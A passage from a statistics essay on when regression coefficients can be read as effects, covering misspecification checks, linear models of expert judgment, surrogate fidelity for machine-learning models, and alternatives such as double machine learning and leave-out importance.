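A coefficient can be correct even if its sign is opposite to that of the input's simple correlation with the output, because suppression can reverse the sign even when the true relationship is linear. In an example from *Reading Multiple Regression from an Ellipsoid Inscribed in the Unit Hypercube* (2026), an input whose correlation with the output is 0.2 has a standardised coefficient of −1. The paper proves that the signs are guaranteed to agree only when the input is uncorrelated with all the others.

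A coefficient's sign can also change when the analyst adds or drops inputs. *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (2026) traces the study of this to Leamer, who found in 1975 that dropping one input can reverse the sign of another's coefficient only if the dropped input has the larger t-statistic (the ratio of a coefficient to its standard error) in absolute value. This condition helps analysts judge how fragile a sign is, but a stable sign may still be wrong.

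### Checks a user can run

Several of these conditions concern only the inputs, so an analyst can check them before looking at any output. Plotting each input against the others shows whether their relations bend. For the six applicants, the average number of certificates rises from 0.5 at zero years to 3.5 at one year, then stays at 3.5 at two years. This bend is enough to warn the analyst that the coefficients may be unreliable. Balabdaoui and Thanei point to standard tests of normality, and Li and Duan recommend examining whether the inputs are elliptically distributed.

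The most common check on the fitted model is a residual plot, which shows the gaps between outputs and fitted values against each input. Least squares removes any linear trend from these plots, so the analyst has to look for a bend. The applicants' average residuals are 0.33, −0.67 and 0.33 at zero, one and two years, a bend that is easy to dismiss on ratings that run from 0 to 16. Residual plots can also miss interactions completely. When two independent inputs are each −1 or 1 and the output is their product, the average residual is zero at every value of either input. *Assumption Lean Regression* notes that misspecification is fairly easy to see with one input and nearly impossible to diagnose when there are more inputs than cases. Achen (2002) argues in *Toward a New Political Methodology* that nobody can know whether a regression fits once it has more than two or three inputs.

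Reweighting the cases and refitting the regression tests the coefficient itself. If the regression function is linear, weighting cases by their inputs does not systematically change the coefficient. Buja and colleagues centre bell-shaped weights on each of the nine deciles of one input, the values that divide the cases into tenths, and refit the regression each time. They plot the nine coefficients along with refits on resampled data to show how much of the variation could be noise.

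In Buja and colleagues' ordinary regression for the Los Angeles census tracts, the share of minority residents has a coefficient of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.16, so it seems unrelated to homelessness. Reweighting reveals a negative association where the share is low and a positive one where it is high. It also strengthens the evidence for vacant property and median income. Buja and colleagues regard misspecification as nearly universal, and they care more about what kind a model has than about whether it has any.

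For the six applicants, a crude version of reweighting is enough to change the coefficient. The coefficient for certificates is −1/3 across all six, but 1 when either those with two years or those with none are left out. A coefficient that stays constant does not prove that the model is right, however. If the output is the product of two independent inputs, reweighting by the first never changes the first coefficient, but reweighting by the second does, so it helps to try the other inputs too.

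The third check is to fit a flexible model and see whether its results differ from the linear model's. A model that adds up separate curves will find curvature but miss interactions, and one that allows interactions needs more data. For a single-index model, *Merging Two Cultures* (2021) suggests a simpler option, which is to plot the outputs against the fitted weighted sum and smooth the points to estimate the unknown curve. It is better to compare the slopes that the two models imply than to compare only their prediction errors, which can mislead. The line already explains 98 per cent of the variance in the six ratings, so a perfect model would predict only slightly better, even though it would change the sign of a coefficient.

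Flexible models can also be unstable. Achen describes simulations of scobit, a version of logistic regression with one extra parameter, on data that satisfied its assumptions. In samples of 500, the coefficients' sampling variances were routinely five to ten times those of logistic regression. In one run, removing a single observation changed the extra parameter from 680,000 to 38. A linear regression may therefore disagree with a flexible model only because of noise, or agree with it only because the sample is too small to detect a curve. Achen prefers to check a finding within subgroups using simple tables. For example, a table could show whether support for liberal abortion laws rises with education among evangelical Protestants, as it does in the whole population.

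### Conditions and permitted readings

| Condition | What the coefficient supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression function | Magnitude, for any change in any case | Claims about effects if there is confounding |
| Narrow range, inputs not too strongly correlated | Approximate magnitude within the range | Changes beyond the range |
| Additive effects, independent inputs | Weighted average slope; sign if the effect is monotone | Magnitude for a single case, if the effect curves |
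| Randomised or factorial inputs, with interactions | Average effect for the design's mix, exact for two-valued inputs; sign if monotone | Effect in a particular combination, or in another mix |
| Saturated discrete controls, one input of interest | Weighted average slope within combinations; sign if monotone | The controls' own effects |
| Jointly normal inputs | Plain average slope; sign if monotone | Large changes or single cases |
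| One weighted sum through a curve, elliptical inputs | Ratios, unless all coefficients are zero; signs if the curve rises | Magnitude for a single case |
| One input, monotone effect | Sign | Magnitude for a single case |
| Several correlated inputs, monotone effects, nothing more | Prediction for the same population | Even the sign |

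## Why a good linear fit does not confirm the weights

Psychologists have long used regression to study how experts make judgments. They give an expert many cases described by the same inputs, record the judgments and regress them on the inputs. They call this policy capturing because they read the coefficients as the expert's policy. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces the idea to 1923, when Henry Wallace suggested linear models for analysing "what is on the corn judge's mind". *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) reports that by the mid-1970s researchers had modelled loan officers, admissions committees, literary critics, trout hatchery employees and US senators. Linear equations accounted for most of the predictable variance in their judgments.

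A good linear fit does not confirm the weights, because a linear model can closely fit judgments that follow a quite different rule, and very different weights can fit almost equally well.

### Hoffman's paramorphic models

Hoffman asked two judges to rate the intelligence of 100 people from nine inputs, and to rate the same profiles again some days later. The fitted regressions' predictions correlated 0.948 and 0.829 with the judges' ratings. No model can perfectly predict an inconsistent judge, so Hoffman adjusted these figures for how well each judge's two rounds agreed. The adjusted correlations were 1 and 0.907. The linear model therefore explained all of the systematic variance in the first judge's ratings, but missed about 18 per cent of it in the second's.

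Hoffman compared judges using the relative weights introduced with the suppressor example. These weights combine each coefficient with the input's correlation with the judgment, and they always add up to 1. For the four job applicants in the first section, the weights are 51 per cent for years and 49 per cent for certificates, because by convention each input gets half of the variance that arises from the two rising together.

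Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the inputs according to how important they thought each was. The points agreed well with the relative weights for the second judge, but clearly disagreed on three of the nine inputs for the first judge, whose ratings the linear model fitted almost perfectly. Either the first judge had poor insight into their own judgments or the weights did not describe how they made them, and we can't tell which from the quality of the fit.

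Hoffman called such models paramorphic, a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so the formula alone describes either mineral correctly but incompletely. A model may likewise reproduce a judge's ratings without showing how the judge produces them. Hoffman's example is a judge whose ratings fit $X+Y$ and $\sqrt{X^2+Y^2+2XY}$ equally well. The two formulas are equal whenever $X+Y$ is positive, so the choice between them doesn't matter if the goal is only to know how the ratings respond to changes in $X$ and $Y$.

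The choice of formula matters when two formulas agree on the cases studied but not on others. Slovic and colleagues cite experiments in which people averaged the inputs, although regression equations, which add them, could describe the judgments. If every profile includes a score for every input, an average is a weighted sum and a regression fits it perfectly. But if a judge sees one score of 8 and then learns of a second score of 6, averaging lowers the rating from 8 to 7, while adding raises it. The same review cites Graesser and Anderson's observation that the mechanism behind a judgment may differ greatly from the algebraic model that fits it.

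Comparing a linear model with a more complex one may not reveal the true form of the relationship. One psychologist, whom Hoffman calls D, said in an interview that he mostly ignored scores near the average and considered some scores only in pairs. Hoffman built a model with these features, and it correlated 0.88 with D's judgments, compared with 0.91 for a plain linear model. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but the result shows only that one translation of D's account into a model fitted worse than the linear model.

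### Rorer's eleven rules

Researchers studying a real judge can't tell whether the judge is linear or their methods are not sensitive enough to detect non-linearity. *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, first presented in 1971, describes how Rorer avoided this problem at the Oregon Research Institute by programming a computer to judge by 11 known rules. Each invented applicant to medical school had three scores from 0 to 3, for an admission test ($x$), college grades ($y$) and an interview ($z$). The computer rated all 64 combinations of scores. Rorer then analysed the ratings as if they came from a person whose rule was unknown, using a linear regression and a quadratic one, which adds squares and products of the inputs.

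| Rule for the rating | Correlation with linear fit | Correlation with quadratic fit |
|---|---|---|
| $x + 2y + 3z$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $x^2 + y^2$ | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| $xy$ | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| $(x+y)^2$ | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| $y^2$ if $x$ is 0 or 1, otherwise $z$ | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Look up one of six ratings in a table | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| The lowest of the three scores | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| The number of scores that are 2 or 3 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
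| High for a 3 and no 0, low for a 0 and no 3, otherwise middling | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| First score of 3 or 0 decides; if none, the total decides | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| First score of 3 or 0 decides; if none, middling | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The last five rows are policies that members of an admissions committee said they used. Rorer concluded that non-linearity is hard to infer even when it exists.

In the third row, the computer multiplied two scores. The linear function correlates 0.88 with the ratings and explains 78 per cent of their variance. Its coefficients for the test and grades are both 1.5, the same as if the computer had added the two scores and multiplied the sum by 1.5. But an applicant with a test score of 0 gains nothing from better grades, while one with a test score of 3 gains three points for each step up in grades. As in the earlier examples of interactions, 1.5 is the correct average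 slope, but the good fit does little to show that the slope varies between applicants.

Rorer also added random error to the ratings. With a reliability of 0.60, meaning that two rounds of ratings of the same applicants would correlate 0.60, the linear model for the multiplying rule predicted a fresh round with a correlation of 0.68 and the quadratic model with 0.76. Random error lowers the highest correlation that any model can reach, which narrows the gap between the models. The linear model fails to capture 22 per cent of the variance in the error-free ratings. That shortfall is only about 13 per cent of the variance in the noisy ratings, because another 40 per cent is noise that no model could predict.

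For nine of the 11 rules, the linear model predicted the second round of noisy ratings better than the first round did. Rorer used this to argue for replacing admissions committees with regressions fitted to their own decisions, a practice called bootstrapping. This is a good argument for using the regressions' predictions, but it doesn't support treating their weights as a description of the rule, because most of these rules were non-linear.

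One of the two kinds of exception Rorer names is sequential rules, in which one score decides which others count. In the fifth row, the computer used the test only to decide which of the other two scores to read. The fitted coefficients are −0.8 for the test, 1.5 for grades and 0.5 for the interview, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that the computer penalised high test scores and gave grades three times the weight of interviews. Raising the test score from 1 to 2 lowers the rating from 9 to 0 for an applicant with top grades and the worst interview, but raises it from 0 to 3 for one with the worst grades and a top interview. A linear model fits the lowest-score rule almost as badly, explaining only a little over half the variance, even though that rule is not sequential.

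The second exception is when one input reverses the meaning of another, as when a committee prefers high test scores in men and low ones in women. Rorer's colleagues had looked for real examples for over ten years, and the only good ones they found involved stock market indicators. Heavy trading is supposed to be a good sign in a rising market and a bad one in a falling market. The same reversal would occur under the multiplying rule if the two scores ran from −1.5 to 1.5 instead of 0 to 3. The interaction would be just as strong, but raising one score would now help some applicants and hurt others, and the linear fit's correlation with the product would fall from 0.88 to 0. Someone following Rorer's advice to discard any variable that adds nothing to a linear regression would then discard both scores.

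### Why lines fit so well

According to Slovic and colleagues, Dawes and Corrigan pointed out in 1974 that researchers had typically applied linear models where the inputs were monotonically related to the output and both contained error. These conditions are enough to produce a good fit, so the linearity found in judges may be a property of linear models rather than of human judgment.

Dawes calls inputs conditionally monotone if a higher value of each one predicts a higher output whatever the values of the others. Any rule with such inputs ranks an applicant whose scores are all high above one whose scores are all low, and so does any weighted sum with positive weights. The rules differ mainly on applicants with mixed scores. For example, an applicant with scores of 3, 3 and 0 gets the lowest rating under the lowest-score rule but does well under the rule that counts strengths.

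Rorer's design included every combination of scores equally often, whereas real inputs tend to rise and fall together. If the two multiplied scores were always equal, the linear fit would correlate 0.96 with their product instead of 0.88. Correlated inputs can improve the fit while removing the cases needed to separate their effects.

Monotonicity also depends on how the analyst codes the inputs, and even for monotone inputs, the scale affects how well a linear model predicts. Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. Dawes reports that 77 per cent of the officers predicted better than linear models of their own judgments. Many of the ratios were highly skewed, and when Goldberg rescaled them to be closer to normal, 72 per cent of the models did better than the officers they modelled.

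With one input, there is a limit to how much explained variance an analyst can lose by treating a monotone relationship as linear. A straight line explains a share $\mathrm{Corr}(X,Y)^2$ of the output's variance. Fairley, Pearl and Verducci (1987), in *The Penalty for Assuming that a Monotone Regression is Linear*, prove that a monotone regression function explains at most

$$\mathrm{Corr}\big[Y,\; G^{-1}(F(X))\big],$$

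where $F$ and $G$ are the cumulative distributions of $X$ and $Y$. The expression $G^{-1}(F(X))$ replaces each input by the output value of the same rank, so an input at the 90th percentile becomes the output's 90th percentile. If $X$ and $Y$ have distributions of the same shape, this replacement is linear and the bound is simply $\mathrm{Corr}(X,Y)$. With a correlation of 0.9, the line explains 81 per cent and the true curve at most 90 per cent. The largest possible loss in this case is 25 percentage points, at a correlation of 0.5. Without monotonicity, the line can explain nothing while the true curve explains almost everything.

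The bound limits how much variance a linear fit can miss, but it does not limit the error in the slope. In the earlier example, the manager gave a 10-point bonus for more than five years of experience, and the regression coefficient was 1.5 points per year. The fitted line explains 75 per cent of the variance in the ratings, even though the true slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold.

### Different weights, similar predictions

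The fit is also insensitive to the weights themselves. Suppose that one judge uses $X+2Y$ and another uses $2X+Y$, with both inputs standardised. The judges disagree completely about which input matters more. Yet if $r$ is the correlation between the inputs, the judges' ratings have a correlation of

$$\frac{4+5r}{5+4r}.$$

The two judges' ratings correlate at 0.80 when the inputs are uncorrelated, as Dawes notes, and at 0.93 when the correlation between the inputs, $r$, is 0.5. In the second case, an analyst who attributed the second judge's weights to the first would predict the first judge's ratings better than a linear model predicts the product of two scores in Rorer's simulation.

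Dawes and Corrigan tested this insensitivity with random weights. They standardised the inputs, fixed each weight's sign from prior knowledge, and drew its size at random, 10,000 times for each of five data sets. The table compares the average result for random weights with the results for models fitted to the judges' predictions, equal weights, and the best possible linear weights. Each figure is a correlation with the actual outcome the judges were trying to predict.

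| Outcome | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Assigned values of ellipses | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

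In all five studies, the models of the judges did better than the judges themselves, but random weights did about as well as those models or better in four of the five. The models' success is therefore little evidence that regression had extracted sound weights from the judges' inconsistent behaviour. The last row also shows that a linear model can predict well when the true relationship is non-linear. The experimenters calculated the value of each ellipse as $ij + jk + ik$ from its size, eccentricity and greyness, so the effect of each input depended entirely on the other two. Adding the inputs with equal weights still predicted the values with a correlation of 0.97.

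Regression can still estimate the weights. With enough cases, least squares easily distinguishes $X+2Y$ from $2X+Y$, and the standard errors show how precise the estimates are. The fitted weights are unstable when there are few cases, and Dawes says an analyst needs 15 or 20 observations per input before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights. Either way, a high correlation between predictions and judgments adds almost nothing to what the standard errors show.

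### Non-linearity that the fit concealed

Much of the evidence for linear models of judgment comes from data Meehl collected. He gave 29 clinicians the scores of 861 psychiatric patients on 11 scales of a questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, and asked them to judge how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg later tested 65 non-linear rules that clinicians commonly used. Only one was significantly related to the part of the actual diagnosis that a linear model missed, no more than would be expected by chance.

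Goldberg also found a reason to keep looking. When clinicians departed from the linear model of their own judgments, their departures correlated with the errors of the linear model of the diagnosis. They were therefore picking up something real that a weighted sum did not contain. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, describes a reanalysis from 1995 that identified part of it. The clinicians responded to the scatter of related scales as well as to their levels:

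$$S = \Big[\sum_k (X_k - \bar X)^2\Big]^{1/2}.$$

For example, one patient might score 60 on each of two psychotic scales, while another scores 80 and 40. Their means are equal, but the scatter is 0 for the first patient and about 28 for the second. Clinicians would tend to judge the second patient more likely to be psychotic, which makes sense because one strong psychotic symptom was enough for the diagnosis. A scale's influence thus depends on whether it is the highest in its group, and no single coefficient can express that.

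In 1998, Ganzach tested the scatter rules on the diagnoses themselves. Adding scatter for the psychotic and neurotic scales to Goldberg's best linear model raised its correlation with the diagnosis from 0.44 to 0.46 in Meehl's data, and from 0.41 to 0.45 in a second set of patients. Someone comparing overall fits could easily dismiss such small gains. Ganzach found the pattern by checking the residuals for a specific rule that clinicians might use. Among the 29 clinicians, those who relied more on psychotic scatter also captured more of what the linear model missed, with a correlation of 0.57.

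### Accurate models and close surrogates

Machine-learning researchers have found the same problem in models that predict equally well. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five classifiers on each of 24 data sets. Four combined many decision trees, and the fifth was a logistic regression. For cases where all five gave the same yes-or-no answer, Thackshanaramana scored each input's contribution with SHAP, a method based on a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. In 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models, the two rankings of the inputs had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

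For defendants whom both models rated as likely to reoffend, prior convictions counted most in XGBoost, one of the tree-based models, while age counted most in the logistic regression. In an income data set, sex was among the leading inputs for the logistic regression but not for XGBoost. An auditor looking for discrimination could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on which model the company chose.

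Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the type of model, but the evidence only partly supports this. Two models can give the same yes or no with quite different probabilities, and the logistic regression was somewhat less accurate on average (79 per cent against about 82), so some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in what the models compute. Agreement between pairs of neural networks was also only 0.552, barely higher than the 0.509 between neural networks and trees. Whatever the cause, models that gave the same answers did not necessarily agree on which inputs mattered.

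*Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science* (Vowels, 2021) includes a simulation, adapted from earlier work by Lundberg and colleagues, in which the true function is known. The simulation generates a yes-or-no output from two inputs in a US health survey and gradually replaces one input's linear effect with a quadratic one. A third input has no effect on the output. As the curvature increases, the logistic regression predicts worse and its coefficient on the third input grows, while XGBoost still gives that input almost no importance. When the relationship is nearly linear, however, the logistic regression predicts better than XGBoost. In a large sample, an input unrelated to the other two would have a coefficient near zero whatever the curvature. The growth must therefore come from correlations among the inputs or from sampling noise, and the simulation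 doesn't separate the two.

Researchers who fit a surrogate to a complex model usually judge it by its fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the model's outputs. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, defines a linearity score for this purpose, the share of variance in a network's output that the best linear surrogate explains:

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{E\big[(f(X)-g(X))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))},$$

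where $f$ is the network and $g$ the surrogate. By this measure, Rorer's multiplying rule would score 0.78. For a network trained on $x\sin x$ the score was about zero, and for one that predicts medical insurance costs it was 0.92.

The insurance surrogate nevertheless predicted the actual costs poorly. It explained 67 per cent of their variance, compared with 87 per cent for the network and 78 per cent for a linear regression fitted directly to the costs. Eshbaugh attributes the network's advantage to parts of its function that the surrogate leaves out. That can explain why the surrogate did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than the direct regression. If the network had matched the regression function exactly, the best linear approximation to it would also have been the best linear predictor of costs, and both linear models would have explained 78 per cent of the variance.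 The difference must come from errors in the network or in how the surrogate was fitted. Either way, the surrogate differed substantially from the line that best describes the data, despite its fidelity of 0.92.

Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, treat fidelity as a test that a surrogate must pass before anyone interprets it. They studied language models trained to score school essays and represented each essay by 61 measurable features, such as sentence length and vocabulary. Random forests, a method based on decision trees, reproduced the models' scores with an $R^2$ of 0.81 to 0.95 on essays not used for fitting. The fidelity test rules out surrogates that fail to reproduce the model, but Hemenway and Wolfe say that it does not reveal the model's internal computation. It also may not settle how important each feature is, because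 many of the 61 are calculated from others, and importance could shift from one to another with little effect on the surrogate's fidelity.

Fidelity also depends on where the analyst measures it. In Eshbaugh's last experiment, a network learned to predict Californian house prices using data from the middle 80 per cent of the income range. A linear surrogate scored about 0.65 within that range and among the highest incomes, but only 0.29 among the lowest. Checking the fit only in the middle range would not have revealed how badly the weights described the network for the poorest tenth.

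## Better-defined single-number summaries

An analyst who wants one number per input can decide what the number should mean before choosing how to estimate it. With least squares, the analyst chooses the method first, and the distribution of the inputs then determines how the slopes are weighted. The alternatives below start by defining the number, though several are harder to estimate than a regression coefficient.

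### Choosing the weights of an average slope

The closest relative of a coefficient is an average slope with weights $w$ that the analyst picks:

$$\theta_w = E\!\left[w(X)\,\frac{\partial\mu(X)}{\partial X_j}\right], \qquad E[w(X)] = 1.$$

*Optimally weighted average derivative effects* (Hines, Diaz-Ordaz and Vansteelandt, 2023) traces the two best-known choices of weight to 1989. Härdle and Stoker gave every case a weight of 1, which gives the average slope over the actual distribution of the inputs. Powell, Stock and Stoker weighted each case by the density of the inputs at its values, so cases with common values count most.

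These choices can give quite different answers for the same curve and data, as they do for $x^2$ when the input is exponentially distributed with mean 1.

| Summary | Value for $x^2$ |
|---|---|
| Regression coefficient | 4 |
| Average slope, all cases weighted equally | 2 |
| Average slope, weighted by density | 1 |
| Average effect of adding 1 to every input | 3 |
| Average effect of adding 2, per unit added | 4 |

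The last two rows describe changes that someone could make. Vansteelandt and Dukes (2020), in *Assumption-lean inference for generalised linear model parameters*, consider such a shift easier to interpret when an intervention of that size is planned. But adding 2 doesn't have twice the effect of adding 1, so the analyst needs a reason for the size of the shift. The last row matches the regression coefficient only by coincidence.

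Analysts often compute an average marginal effect. They fit a flexible model, raise the input slightly in each case, divide the change in the prediction by the size of the increase, and average the results over the cases. However, a model can predict well and still have inaccurate slopes. Hines and colleagues give the example of decision trees, whose predictions form flat steps with a slope of zero almost everywhere.

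Integration by parts gives a route that needs no slopes at all. For one input with density $f$,

$$E[\mu'(X)] = E\!\left[-\frac{f'(X)}{f(X)}\,Y\right].$$

With a normal input, the multiplier $-f'/f$ is $(X-m)/\mathrm{Var}(X)$ and the formula returns the regression coefficient, as Stein's lemma implies. With other inputs, the analyst has to estimate the density and divide by it, so small errors become large where cases are rare. Density weights cancel that division, which is the main practical argument for them. The formula also requires the density to fall to zero at the edges of the range. For an input spread evenly from 0 to 1, $f'$ is zero throughout, so the formula gives 0 for $x^2$ although the average slope is 1. Newer methods start from the slopes of a fitted model and use the multiplier to correct for the model's prediction errors.

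### Partialling out with a flexible model

When inputs are correlated, a coefficient can go wrong because a straight line describes the relation among the inputs badly. The repair is to describe that relation with a flexible model. For an input of interest $T$ and other inputs $X$, the steps are:

1. Predict $T$ from $X$ with a flexible model, which gives an estimate of $E[T \mid X]$.
2. Subtract the prediction from $T$.
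3. Predict the output from $X$ in the same way, and subtract that prediction too.
4. Regress what remains of the output on what remains of $T$.

Each certificate was worth one point in the example of the six applicants, but the ordinary regression gave certificates a coefficient of −1/3. Subtracting the average number of certificates among applicants with the same number of years leaves −0.5 or 0.5 for each applicant. Doing the same with the ratings leaves each applicant with the same value as before. Regressing the adjusted ratings on the adjusted certificates therefore gives a slope of 1, the correct value.

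As a shortcut, Kunievsky proposes running the usual regression with the estimate of $E[T \mid X]$ added as a control. The average of $T$ given the controls is then linear in them, because it equals one of them. For the applicants, this regression also gives 1.

The four-step version goes back to Robinson (1988). Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018) adapted it to machine learning, and economists now call it double machine learning. Adjusting the output is optional in the linear procedure, but here it protects against mistakes in the first step. In the electricity example, where $T$ was $X^2$ plus noise, the false coefficient on $T$ was 2/3. If a flexible model captures 90 per cent of the curve in each relation, adjusting only $T$ lowers the false coefficient to 0.196. Adjusting both $T$ and the output lowers it to 0.020, because the two errors multiply. Vansteelandt and Dukes note that if each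 error shrinks faster than $N^{-1/4}$ as the sample of $N$ cases grows, the resulting bias becomes negligible compared with the sampling noise.

However, predicting $T$ well matters more than predicting the output well. If the output is $T$ itself, so that the true slope is 1, the estimated slope is still 1 with a perfect model of $T$ and a useless model of the output, but it is 1/3 with a perfect model of the output and a flat-line model of $T$. Effort should therefore go first to modeling the relation among the inputs.

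Flexible models can also fit the noise in the cases used to train them. To avoid this, analysts predict each case with a model fitted to other cases, a practice called cross-fitting. Vansteelandt and Dukes recommend dividing the data into ten parts and predicting each part from the other nine.

With good enough predictions, the procedure removes both the shrinkage and the bias that linear adjustment causes. What it estimates is

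$$\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(T,Y \mid X)]}{E[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid X)]},$$

which is still a weighted average that favours values of $X$ at which $T$ varies more. In a simulation by Hines and colleagues, the slope averages 0.5 across cases, but this formula gives 0.36, because the input varies most where its slope tends to be small. Nor does the procedure remove confounding by anything outside $X$. For that, *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (2025) derives bounds on an average slope when an unrecorded variable is at work.

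### Assumption-lean targets

Vansteelandt and Dukes extend this approach to logistic regression and its relatives. They begin by supposing that the analyst already knows the regression function, and ask how to summarise it in one number. Their answer is

$$\beta = \frac{E\big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(T,\; g(\mu(T,X)) \mid X\big)\big]}{E[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid X)]},$$

where $g$ converts the average output to the scale of the model, such as log-odds for a yes-or-no output. In ordinary regression $g$ changes nothing, and the formula is the one above.

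They chose this target by three criteria. It should equal the familiar coefficient when the usual model is right. It should make sense for both yes-or-no and graded inputs, without requiring a density estimate. And it should be a weighted average of what one would report for people who share the same $X$. The least-squares coefficient can fail the third criterion. *Assumption Lean Regression* uses nearly the same name for a different approach that keeps the best linear predictor as the target.

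Estimation on the log-odds scale needs an extra step, because a single yes or no has no finite log-odds. Vansteelandt and Dukes take the log-odds of the predicted probability $p$ and add the correction $(Y-p)/(p(1-p))$. They then subtract the average of the predicted log-odds given $X$, and regress the result on $T$ minus its average given $X$.

In one of their simulations, a yes-or-no input raises everyone's log-odds by 0.3, and the square of another variable affects both that input and the output. Ordinary logistic regression with linear controls converges on −0.28, so a larger sample only makes the wrong sign look more certain. The new target is the correct value, 0.3, but estimates of it were still far too low in the smaller samples. With random forests as the flexible models, they averaged about 0.13 in samples of 500 and 0.26 in samples of 2,000. The 95 per cent intervals contained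 the target 89 and 93 per cent of the time, respectively.

In their analysis of 2,500 births in Washington State, the choice of method hardly mattered. Linear regression estimated that a support programme for low-income pregnant women reduced birth weight by 14 grams, and the new method estimated a reduction of 4 grams. Both intervals extended more than 60 grams either side of the estimate.

### The price of equal weights

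Equal weights are an alternative to weighting by residual variance, but Kunievsky's third result shows that they lose precision. Among all average slopes whose weights add up to 1 and fall to zero at the edges of the range, the regression's weights have the lowest variance bound when the noise variance is constant. The bound is the smallest variance that a well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples.

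A short argument gives the reason. Such estimators in effect multiply each output by some number $\alpha(T,X)$ and average the products. To give an average slope, $\alpha$ must average zero at each $X$ and satisfy $E[\alpha T] = 1$. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the bound is $\sigma^2E[\alpha^2]$, divided by the number of cases. Let $\tilde T = T - E[T \mid X]$. Since $\alpha$ averages zero at each $X$, $E[\alpha\tilde T]$ is also 1, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

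$$1 = E[\alpha\tilde T]^2 \le E[\alpha^2]\,E[\tilde T^2], \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma^2E[\alpha^2] \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{E[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid X)]}.$$

The two sides are equal only if $\alpha$ is proportional to $\tilde T$, the multiplier that partialling out uses. Hines and colleagues had already derived a more general version, in which less noisy cases get more weight. Both calculations hold the distribution of the inputs fixed, so they leave out the sampling variation that arises when the inputs are random and the relationship is curved.

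The gain in precision can be very large. Suppose the population is split evenly into two groups, and $T$ is normal with variance 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. The bound is $1.98\sigma^2$ with the regression's weights and $50.5\sigma^2$ with equal weights, so the equally weighted average needs about 25 times as many cases for the same precision. But the regression's weights give the second group only 1 per cent of the total weight. If the slope is 1 in the first group and 5 in the second, the regression's target is 1.04, while the average slope over people is 3.

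Hines and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that such weights amount to "moving the goalposts", but defend them for small or noisy samples and for exploratory work with no particular intervention in mind. That seems right, as long as nobody reports the result as a population average.

Their own data show that the equally weighted alternative can be imprecise and can depend heavily on the estimation method. In 1,732 patients taking the anticoagulant warfarin, they estimated how the weekly dose affects a standard measure of clotting time, given 13 patient characteristics. The variance-weighted estimate was 0.0019 units per milligram, three times its standard error. Weighting the slopes at different patient characteristics equally gave 0.0013, only 1.4 times its standard error. Another method of estimating the same equally weighted average gave 0.091, nearly 70 times as much.

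*Semiparametrically efficient estimation of the average linear regression function* (2018) notes that when everyone has the same slope, a method that lets slopes vary will generally be less precise than one that assumes a common slope. Kunievsky gives efficiency and stability as the reasons researchers with many controls still use regression.

### Slopes that cancel

More data does not help when positive and negative slopes cancel. For $x^2$ with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, the regression coefficient is zero, and so is every other average slope whose weights are symmetric around zero, including the equally weighted and density-weighted averages.

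Averaging the absolute slope instead gives 1, but loses the direction. Brannath and Scharpenberg's proposed measure of influence, the largest change in the mean output, also avoids the cancellation. It is zero only if the average output does not depend on the input, and for this curve it is about 0.30. It has no sign either, and no single number can show both that the input matters and that its effect reverses.

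### Importance by removal

Another summary that survives cancellation is the accuracy lost when the analyst leaves an input out and refits the model. With $\mu_{-j}$ for the regression function of the remaining inputs, importance by removal is

$$\psi_j = E\big[(Y-\mu_{-j}(X))^2\big] - E\big[(Y-\mu(X))^2\big].$$

Statisticians call it LOCO, for "leave out covariates". *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) extends the idea to other measures of accuracy and defines importance independently of any particular prediction algorithm.

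For $x^2$ on −1 to 1, removing the input increases the mean squared error by 4/45, the whole variance of the output. The measure also gets the electricity example right. Removing $T$ does not reduce accuracy, because $X$ determines the output, but removing $X$ does.

Duplicate inputs defeat it. Suppose that a data set records height in both centimetres and inches. If the analyst removes either column, the refitted model uses the other and predicts exactly as well, so both columns score zero however much height matters. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, show why by working out the linear case:

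$$\psi_j = \beta_j^2\; E\big[(X_j - E[X_j \mid X_{-j}])^2\big],$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for the other inputs. The second factor is the part of the input's variance that the others cannot predict, which is zero for a duplicate. For two jointly normal inputs with a correlation of 0.8, it is 36 per cent of the variance. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) reports that in a simulated linear model the score of the one important input shrank in this way at that correlation.

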